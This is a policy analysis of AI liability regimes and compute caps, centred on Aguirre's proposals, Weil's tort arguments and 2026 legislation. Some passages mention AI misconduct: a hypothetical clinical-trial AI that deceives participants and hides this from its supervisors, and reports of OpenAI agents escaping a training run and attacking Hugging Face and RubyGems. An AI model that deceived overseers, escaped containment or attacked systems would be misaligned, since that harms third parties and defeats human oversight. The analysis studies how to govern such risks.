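It makes some sense that Aguirre reserves strict liability for systems that might act against everyone's wishes, and leaves human misuse to licensing and the criminal law. But as long as liability is the only new rule, the developer of a dangerous passive system would face almost nothing beyond existing law.

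### Cheaply trained systems

Aguirre's computation safe harbor does not depend on a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. A system strong in all three and trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would qualify on the developer's own estimate, without anyone examining what it could do.

Kimi K2 gives an idea of how much a developer can do below the threshold. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2025 as an open-weight model for use in agents. Moonshot reported that the model uses about 32 billion of its parameters (the trained weights) for each word fragment, and that it trained on 15.5 trillion fragments. Engineers usually estimate six operations per active parameter per fragment:

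6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the safe-harbor threshold and a three-hundredth of the cap. A host would also stay under the operation threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s until it produced about 150 million tokens a second, assuming roughly two operations per active parameter for each token.

Kimi K2 probably doesn't match human experts across a broad range of tasks, so Moonshot could claim that it is weak anyway. But the company could spend thirty times as much on a successor and keep the safe harbor, however capable and autonomous that successor was.

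Aguirre's accounting rules narrow the gap slightly. Developers often train a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), a technique called distillation, and he counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If Moonshot had used GPT-4 as the teacher, the total would have been about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still well below the threshold. The total would have exceeded the threshold only if the teacher had been trained with nearly 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The rule is also difficult to apply when the teacher belongs to a competitor that doesn't publish its figures, because the student's developer has to supply the estimate.

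The gap will probably grow as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, something that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in about two and a half years. He doesn't claim that general systems will improve as fast.

Licensing would close the gap, since RT-3 applies at any level of computation. Until then, a legislature could set a threshold far below 10²⁶ FLOP, which Aguirre's wording ("at least") allows. It could also presume that a system trained with little computation is protected, and let a victim rebut this by showing that the system has all three properties. Small developers would still avoid the cost of a safety case, and an AGI trained with little computation would lose its protection.

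### Abnormally dangerous activities

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of accident law that many American state courts follow, gives the existing test for an abnormally dangerous activity. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is "not one of common usage" (reprinted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*).

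The law school's handout uses the example of a farmer who burns the straw on his fields. Even with every sensible precaution, such fires spread to a neighbor's land about one time in ten. That looks like a highly significant risk that care cannot remove. But if most farmers in the area burn their straw, a court could call it common usage, and the neighbor would then have to prove carelessness.

Aguirre's argument that nobody knows how to control an AGI fits the reasonable-care requirement well, but a plaintiff would have to prove it in court. A developer could reply that better isolation or monitoring would have prevented the harm, which would make it an ordinary negligence case. The developer might still lose, but the victim would have to show which precaution was missing.

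Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how the court describes it. Millions of people use AI agents, but few companies train the most powerful ones. A court could apply strict liability if it defined the activity as training, but probably would not if it defined the activity as use. As more businesses adopt such systems, the developer's argument against strict liability gets stronger, even if the systems become more dangerous.

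Shavell (2024), an economic study of accident law, calls the common-usage condition a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common activity from strict liability, however dangerous. An earlier version, Shavell (2018), found that the United States was the only country to use the condition to limit strict liability, and that very few activities clearly count as uncommon.

The precedents are discouraging for Aguirre. He cites the strict liability that courts and regulators have imposed on transporting explosives, poisons and radioactive waste. But in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a manufacturer that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail. Illinois Courts list further refusals, including one involving the manufacture of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. vLex's *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement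 (Second) of Torts* (2016) reports that a federal court in Nebraska held in 2005 that the doctrine covers activities and not products. A developer could therefore argue that it merely sold a product.

Section 20 also covers only physical harm, so it would usually not apply to an agent that emptied bank accounts or destroyed a company's records. Aguirre wants strict liability for any harm. His proposal depends on new legislation, because a court applying the existing doctrine would probably impose much narrower liability.

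### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil makes the fullest argument for relying on liability. He starts from the fact that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Governments can tax greenhouse gases because each ton does roughly the same damage, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. With AI, he thinks, nobody can say in advance how much risk a given decision at a company adds, but people can often trace the harm afterwards. He therefore prefers to make the developer pay after the harm occurs.

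Weil wants the liability to be strict because negligence law requires only reasonable care, which in practice means established precautions, and none of those make very powerful AI safe. A company that had adopted the standard precautions would gain nothing under negligence law by inventing better ones, but under strict liability it would save money whenever it prevented harm. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

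Ordinary compensation cannot work after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or stops the courts from functioning. Weil proposes charging companies for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in proportion to how much worse the accident could have been.

He gives an example with invented numbers. An AI system running a clinical trial tricks or pressures 100 people into taking a risky drug, and hides this from the people and the software supervising it. Each participant suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also decides that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, which is split among the 100 participants, so each receives another $20 million.

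The punitive damages in this example are 200 times the compensation, and American law puts two obstacles in the way of such an award. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has suggested that few awards above nine times the compensation satisfy constitutional due process. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could change the rules on punitive damages. A statute could drop the malice requirement, but it could not so easily remove a constitutional limit.

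The 0.2% estimate is also a problem, because if one expert witness said 0.02% and another said 2%, the punitive damages would range from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and have to make it before any failure has given them evidence. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

The $2 billion also covers the whole risk only if a smaller accident is certain to happen first and reach a court. If the chance of that were one in ten, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly when such early accidents are unlikely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without doing much about catastrophic ones. He would therefore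 make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, which the jury would also have to estimate, so that companies save the most by preventing small harms where doing so also makes a catastrophe less likely.

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should fill gaps until regulation arrived. Aguirre agrees with them that liability should come first, but shares Weil's preference for strict liability. Weil's version differs from Aguirre's mainly in scope, because it would hold developers responsible for the risks they create whether or not a system has all three properties. The maker of a passive expert adviser would therefore not be automatically exempt.

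### Limited assets and insurance

A company cannot lose more than it owns, which weakens every rule that relies on damages. If the developer in Weil's example had $50 billion in assets, it could pay at most a twentieth of the catastrophe's cost, so a 0.2% risk would give it an expected loss of only $100 million. The public would bear the other $1.9 billion of expected harm.

Much smaller claims can already exceed what an AI company has. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that imitate characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Families had sued over children who harmed or killed themselves after using its chatbots, and several American states had also sued. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming legal, regulatory and operational problems. The company listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million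 each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so lawsuits were probably not the only cause. Still, people with unresolved claims now depend on what a bankruptcy court can distribute.

Joint and several liability helps plaintiffs when a richer company shares responsibility. Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. The settlement doesn't establish that Google was liable, but it shows why plaintiffs look for a second defendant.

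Weil's main answer is compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that might have to pay would examine the system first, and a developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) would require insurance for training too. That now looks wise because, according to an account reported in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), OpenAI's agents got out of a training run that year and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A policy that began at deployment would have started too late to cover the attack.

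Insurance coverage is also limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as a practical threshold for whether AI companies could pay, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that sum. That would pay for a very bad industrial accident, but for only 2% of the catastrophe in Weil's example.

The nuclear industry has dealt with this ceiling through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which power companies buy insurance up to a limit and the public bears most of the risk beyond it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested it as a model for AI. Weil objects that this bargain makes sense only when regulators know how to make the technology safe, as they do for reactors but not for advanced AI. He wants developers to worry about extreme losses, but a law like Price-Anderson would shift most of that risk to the public.

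### Proving the cause

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault but must still prove that a particular system caused the harm, and the developer often holds the evidence. In May 2026 an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to suspend new registrations. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. A more careful agent would not have left that clue, which would make causation harder for a victim to prove.

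*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that when a company has kept good records, courts should use them to reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned an action together, and divide liability accordingly. The paper accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when this evidence is unavailable. It may often be unavailable for systems with real autonomy, since much of their planning happens with no person present.

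Aguirre expects the safe harbors to encourage record-keeping, because a developer needs records to make a safety case. But a company that qualifies for a safe harbor through low computation needs no records of how its system behaves. A legislature could help victims more directly by requiring every developer of agents to keep and disclose logs.

### Open-weight developers

The regime would be hardest on open-weight developers. They cannot withdraw a model, see who is running it, or stop somebody from removing its safeguards, yet joint and several liability could make them pay for all the resulting harm. Developers of a strong general model would struggle to claim most of the safe harbors, because the model is neither weak nor narrow, and it is not passive either if others can easily turn it into an agent. Their realistic option is the safe harbor for systems trained with little computation,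 which would therefore protect many of the open releases that worry Aguirre most.

Weil accepts that liability can cover part of this harm. If terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of Meta's open model Llama 4 (a future model when he wrote), he thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta responsible. He excludes indirect effects. For example, Chinese companies might learn from Llama, OpenAI might cut corners to stay ahead of them, and an OpenAI system might then hurt somebody, but no court would make Meta pay for that. He concludes that governments may need to regulate open releases directly.

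A university or a small company could reasonably complain that no insurer would cover unlimited liability for strangers' modifications. Aguirre's side answers that the developer chose an irreversible release. This argument is persuasive if the model was already dangerous when released. But if a later developer added most of the danger through heavy retraining, it would be fairer to make that developer pay first and hold the original one liable only for what it could have foreseen.

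### The law in late 2026

No US federal statute resembles Aguirre's regime. The Trump administration favors liability in principle but wants to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others argue that relying on existing law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak. Few precedents settle how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between a developer and a customer.

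Companies already use contracts to try to settle the second question. The law firm Dickinson Wright describes one AI provider's updated terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An injured outsider has not signed those terms and could still sue the provider. Under joint and several liability, the outsider could collect the full amount from the provider, but the provider might then use the contract to recover the money from its customer.

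New Jersey is considering true strict liability. According to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, Assembly Bill A5607 would make a provider pay for any injury to a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. An Assembly committee approved the bill in October 2026, but neither house had passed it. It covers almost any software that simulates conversation, including simple customer-service bots that would easily qualify for Aguirre's safe harbors. Because the bill protects users, it would do little for a bystander harmed by an agent.

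Two proposals in the US Senate would use product liability:

- The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective designs and missing warnings, as Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, explains.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 goes further. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, reports that it includes strict liability claims, makes developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm, and voids contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

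Product liability is "strict" in a narrower sense than Aguirre's, because the victim usually has to show that the product was defective. Showing that a neural network was defective may be nearly as hard as showing fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers liability without any proof of fault viable for AI, but notes that accident law has mostly required fault.

Other proposals still base liability on fault. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make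 it easier for third parties to sue developers. New Jersey's bill leaves out these bystanders.

Aguirre's criminal penalties and court orders have closer counterparts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. It would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for company decision-makers who recklessly violate the ban, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

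On halting a system, the proposals differ over who must go to court:

- Under a draft bill from Anthropic, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.
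- Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block a release itself and leaving the company to challenge the decision in court, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

Anthropic's version is closer in form to Aguirre's injunctions. But Aguirre wants the developer to bear the burden of proof, and the Senate version is closer to his view on that point.

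The European Union has moved further with product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but they do not have to prove fault. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so it would not cover some open-weight developers.

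A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense would matter a great deal for a system that behaved well in every test and badly afterwards. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company hacked by an agent would have to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a developer's fault and an AI system's output. It has since withdrawn the proposal, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes.

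## The compute caps and how they work with the three-property test

The compute caps allow at most 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train an AI system and at most 10²⁰ FLOP/s to run it. On the more natural reading of Aguirre's table, they apply regardless of the system's autonomy, generality or intelligence.

Keep the Future Human gives a rough conversion into hardware. About 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was common in AI data centers at the time, run at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the running cap equals about 100,000 of them. A cluster of that size at full speed would reach the training cap in under four months:

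10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

A real training run would take longer, perhaps most of a year, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The training cap is about fifty times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Even a simple count needs a definition of one operation. Aguirre notes that a chip's speed can vary tenfold or more with the precision of its arithmetic, and he suggests 16-bit operations as the standard. Yet he treats 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as equal to 1,000 H100s. At 16 bits, the B200 is much less than ten times as fast as the H100, so his figure probably assumes lower precision. The law would need an official conversion rate, and developers would choose whichever precision counted least against the cap.

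### How the limits changed

| Version of Aguirre's essay | Training cap | Running cap | Cluster that needs remote permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Left blank | Left blank | Same as the running cap |
| September 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (about 10 H100s) | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| March 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

Within six months the training cap rose tenfold and the running cap ten-thousandfold. Aguirre offered the 2024 caps, 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running, as examples, but his reasoning about them is fairly clear. Training GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, which he thought might mark the border between systems that compete with people and systems that surpass them, and the training cap left some room above that. The running cap was the top of his estimate of the computing speed GPT-4 needed to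 produce text at human speed.

He explains the 2025 training cap only by noting that it exceeded the compute used to train any system at the time, and adds that better evidence might justify another number. He gives no reason for the new running cap, but a note elsewhere in the essay suggests one. OpenAI's o3 probably spent 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. To keep up with that person, o3 would need about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In both versions, then, the running cap is close to the FLOP/s a leading system of the time would need to keep pace with a human.

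But the same cap also applies to systems that need far less computation. GPT-4 used about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations for each token (a word or part of a word), and Aguirre estimates that seven tokens a second keeps up with human thought. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, GPT-4 could produce about 180,000 tokens a second, or roughly 25,000 times human speed. The 2024 cap would have prevented a model like GPT-4 from running this fast, but the 2025 cap does not. In Aguirre's example of the chief executive who cannot control her company, the staff worked only a hundred times faster than she did.

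The higher cap restricts everyone else less. The 2024 limit equaled about thirty of the best consumer graphics cards, and Aguirre expected a single card to reach it in about a decade. The 2025 limit equals about 300,000 of those cards. The threshold for remote permission also rose, from about ten H100s to about a thousand, which would exempt most university laboratories and small companies.

### What counts toward the caps

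Appendix A of Keep the Future Human derives its accounting rules from one principle. A computation counts toward an AI output if changing the result of that computation could have changed the output. Developers have to assume that it could unless they have a clear reason to think otherwise. The count goes back through training and data preparation, including the work of any other AI that supplied data, and stops only where a person made a significant change to the input. Aguirre applies the principle to three common cases:

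- **Fine-tuning.** A developer who trains an existing model further adds the new computation, and whatever went into preparing the new data, to the original model's total. A model that took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the cap after another 3 × 10²⁶.
- **Distillation.** The teacher's training counts, as in the Kimi K2 example.
- **Discarded trials.** If a company trains several models and people decide which to keep, the rejected ones don't count.

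The exemption for discarded trials is generous. If a company trains ten models at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP each and its engineers keep the best, the company has used nine times the cap, but the model it keeps is legal. If a program picks the best model instead, all ten runs affected the output, so the total is 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the model is illegal. An engineer who always keeps the model with the highest score exercises little judgment, and Aguirre doesn't specify whether the exemption would still apply.

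"Significant" is also undefined. AI systems now write training data, filter it, and write some of the code that trains their successors. By Aguirre's principle, all of this counts toward the cap unless a person has changed it significantly. Correcting a few lines of code probably shouldn't be enough, but a company close to the cap would have an incentive to claim that it was.

The cap is also ambiguous for agents. Aguirre's table limits the compute used in training, whereas his main text limits "the total compute going into any AI model output", which includes the compute used to run the model. The difference is negligible for a chatbot that answers one question and starts afresh, but it can be large for an agent with a memory, because everything the agent has done may affect what it does next. If an agent's model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the agent then ran at the maximum legal speed,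 it would use up the other half of its allowance in 58 days and have to stop, unless a person had made a significant change to its inputs. The main text therefore limits how long a powerful agent can run. This might be a useful safeguard, but Aguirre doesn't mention it.

### One model with millions of users

The running cap is even harder to interpret. Aguirre defines the rate as the computation that goes into the next output in a series, divided by the time since the last one. Different users' conversations with the same model don't affect each other, so by this definition each has its own rate, and none would come near 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But he also says that the rate for a model running steadily is approximately the speed of the whole cluster, which counts everyone's conversations together.

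Today's companies would exceed the cap under the second reading. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 across research, training and running its models. The world total then exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. OpenAI therefore used at least 1.5 million, fifteen times the running cap. If a tenth of that served one popular model, the service would be illegal, even if each user asked only for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula.

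The first reading fits the purpose better. Aguirre describes the limit as applying to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", so a million copies that never communicate are a million separate systems. If the copies exchange messages and divide up a project, their rates should be added together, because each one's work can affect the others'. This reading would catch a large group of cooperating agents without outlawing popular chatbots. It would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to know which copies were communicating and could not simply measure the speed of a data center.

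### What the caps add to the three-property test

Aguirre aims the caps at superintelligence and the three-property test at dangerous systems that the caps allow. Each system falls into one of four groups:

| | All three properties strong | Two or fewer strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Above either cap** | The cap prohibits the system, even if regulators misjudge its properties. Aguirre expects superintelligence to be here. | The cap prohibits the system, even if it is harmless, such as an enormous model that only forecasts the weather. |
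| **Below both caps** | The caps miss it. The test puts it in RT-3, provided regulators recognize all three properties. | The caps miss it. The test puts it in RT-0 to RT-2, even if it could help somebody make a weapon. |

The compute caps and the three-property test fail in different ways, which is a good reason to have both. If a company trains a system with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and insists that it is passive, regulators don't need to decide whether that is true, because the system exceeds the cap. The test still applies if another company builds an autonomous expert generalist with a tenth of the permitted computation.

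Neither rule does much about a system in the bottom right of the table, which is below the compute caps and lacks at least one of the three properties. A passive expert adviser in biology can be such a system. Below the caps, oversight depends entirely on regulators' judgments about the three properties, which the caps were meant to avoid. If regulators wrongly decide that a system there lacks a property, for instance because they underestimate how easily somebody could make it autonomous, the caps don't help.

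Aguirre acknowledges two ways around a cap on neural networks. Somebody might in principle write a superintelligence as ordinary code, without a neural network. Sooner than that, somebody might get the same result by connecting enough smaller networks, each of them legal. His 2025 accounting rules partly address the second route because they add up the compute of all the networks behind an output, but someone could still connect many networks that each use little compute and stay under the cap. He thinks such a system would be easier to manage than one giant network, but only if its designers designed it so that people could monitor and understand it.

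He also expects the caps to help more transparent designs compete. Building a system from many understandable parts takes more engineering than training one huge network, but it becomes the practical choice if the law prohibits the huge network. Developers could also divide a fixed compute budget differently, using perhaps half for general training and the rest to build great skill in a narrower range of tasks. To support his view that humanity would lose little, Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who says models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth".

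It is uncertain whether a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is low enough to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre notes that the human brain's capacity is roughly estimated at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s over thirty years gives about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the comparison is valid, the cap allows a hundred times the computation of a human upbringing and education. People start with brains shaped by evolution, so the comparison may understate the computation a machine needs. But current methods probably learn much less efficiently than they could, and a better method might far exceed human ability while staying under the cap.

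### How close the largest models are

No public estimate seems to put any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, but one is very close. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes figures from the *New York Times* showing that OpenAI's training runs grew from 18 quintillion operations for GPT-1 in 2018 to "nearly an octillion" for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. An octillion is 10²⁷. He describes the increase as fifty-million-fold, which gives a rough figure for Astra:

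(1.8 × 10¹⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 90% of the cap. A mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also found that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the next large model from a leading company will probably exceed the cap.

Astra may already exceed the cap under Aguirre's rules, which count more computation than the usual estimates do. Suppose each OpenAI model took five times as much computation as the one before, and each helped to prepare its successor's training data. Counting all the earlier models would add 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on, or a quarter of Astra's own computation. Astra's total would then be about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI could bring the total back under the cap by showing that people had substantially rewritten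 the data. The supposedly precise limit would then depend on how much editing counts as substantial.

Outsiders have little information about how much computation many closed models used. There seems to be no public figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has estimated a language model's computation from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for research but would not work for enforcing a cap. If a company found a way to get the same scores with a third of the computation, the estimate would be three times too high.

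The RAND Forecasting Initiative faces the same problem when it asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. To settle the question, it will accept developers' statements first, Epoch AI's estimates if developers have made none, and expert opinion if those estimates are no longer available, but a court could not convict a company on such evidence.

Keep the Future Human would require developers to report the computation behind every model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. European law already uses the 10²⁵ figure for other duties. Developers would at first submit good-faith estimates each quarter. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of its computation totals. Aguirre wants a standards body to write the counting rules. He notes that existing guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, are less precise and leave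 out some of the computation he would include.

### Better algorithms

The caps limit operations, but developers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log *g* years. For image recognition, a tenfold fall took about two and a half years. Published rates for language models are higher. A tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and about 1.3 years if *g* is 6.

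At these two rates, the compute needed to match the largest system Aguirre's cap allowed would have fallen from 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ or 5 × 10²⁵ by November 2026, twenty months after he published the cap. Both figures are rough, since efficiency is hard to measure and a trick that works on small models may not work on large ones. Still, a fixed cap gets weaker every year. As systems move from the top row of the earlier table to the bottom row, regulators lose a measurement and have to rely on the three-property test instead.

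The training cap doesn't cover gains from running a model for longer. A reasoning model such as o3 writes out and checks many steps before it answers, and often does better with more time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56%, while its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%, according to figures in Aguirre. Human experts averaged 70%. Some of that improvement came from extra training, which the cap would count, but letting the finished model think for longer doesn't add to the training total.

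The running cap only slows such a system down. A problem that needed 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times the most that o3 used on a puzzle, would take 28 hours at the maximum legal speed. The delay would matter in a fast-moving emergency, but not to somebody designing a weapon or a better AI. A cap on total compute that counted running as well as training, as in Aguirre's main text, would eventually stop the work, but only after about a hundred such problems if training had used none of the allowance.

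FLOP/s also becomes a less informative measure as engineers make models run more efficiently. Bogaart and colleagues report that gains in inference performance can be much larger than one would predict from raw FLOP/s, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to measure them. Aguirre estimated that GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match human speed, while a later model of similar ability needed as little as a tenth of that. A company could therefore get up to ten times as much work under the same cap.

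### Lowering the caps

Aguirre responds that governments can change the caps. Under Appendix B of Keep the Future Human, an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set the limits in discussion with the countries that signed the agreement. It could lower them to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. Before the agency set any limits, the US government would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and would warn other countries that the US might resume such runs if they refused to stop theirs.

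An adjustable cap is better than a fixed one, but the agency would soon have to reduce it below the compute used to train existing models. To cancel out efficiency gains since March 2025, the cap would already have to be 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP or less, which is about a third of the estimate for Grok 4 and less than a fifth of the estimate for Astra. Companies would have to withdraw those models unless the agency exempted models trained before the reduction. An exemption would give companies an incentive to train the largest models they could before each reduction.

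A lower cap is also harder to enforce. Under Aguirre's plan, only clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more need remote permission. A cluster just below that size would take over thirty years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the agency can safely ignore it. If the cap fell to 10²⁵ FLOP, the same cluster could exceed it in about four months. The agency would then have to monitor much smaller clusters, which would weaken the plan's main attraction, that it affects only a few large companies.

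Growth in hardware makes this worse. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The world's 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026 could have formed 150 clusters that could each reach the original cap in 116 days, or 15,000 that could each reach 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of it. Aguirre thinks both would first have to decide for their own reasons that they didn't want superintelligence, and that verification would then assure each that the other was keeping its word. He sees the caps as a way to gain time, and admits that they will get harder to maintain and may eventually become irrelevant.

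### Stricter proposals

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, relies less on any single number. It would ban superintelligence, along with systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environment their developers put them in. Its international body would set computation thresholds and lower them as algorithms improved. The bans would apply to a system that was designing its own successor even if it was efficient enough to stay under the cap. But somebody would have to decide what "improving other AI systems" means when AI already helps engineers write code and design chips, so the bans need the same kind of judgment as the three-property test. In a note, *Keep the Future Human* recommends similar prohibitions on systems that replicate themselves, escape containment or improve themselves autonomously, but Aguirre's table does not include them.

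In 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an international agreement on AI training. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate given earlier, so the agreement would have prohibited its training.

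MIRI's team wants to stop progress well before the danger point, because nobody knows where that point is. Its draft would let people keep using existing AI but not train anything much more capable. The team also takes efficiency more seriously than Aguirre does. Its draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient, since that research would undermine any limit on computation. This closes a gap, but a government can count chips much more easily than it can police ideas, some of which researchers could test on a few machines and publish anonymously.

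The draft also brings clusters of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. By Aguirre's conversion, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the monitoring threshold suits the cap. The threshold is also close to the running limit that Aguirre suggested in 2024 and later raised by a factor of 10,000. Because its cap is so high, his later plan is much less intrusive and relies much more on the three-property test.

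### Verification in hardware

Aguirre wants the chips to help enforce the caps. Each AI chip can hold a secret cryptographic key that lets it sign messages, much as a modern phone proves that it is running approved software. Keep the Future Human describes how a chip with such a key could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The chip could also stop after a set number of operations until it received a new license from a "governor", by default the company that sold it. Several governors could share control, so that no one company or country could grant permission alone.

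An inspector can also use the key to find out roughly where a chip is, by sending the chip a message and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometers away. Replies to several stations narrow down the location.

Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version, and that companies have long locked or unlocked product features remotely. Apple, for example, can disable a stolen phone. A software update could bring some existing chips into the system, but a durable version would need new generations of chips, and millions of older ones are already in use. He proposes that inspectors see only usage data, not the models. Even so, he expects objections about privacy and concedes that the plan would look rather like nationalizing computation.

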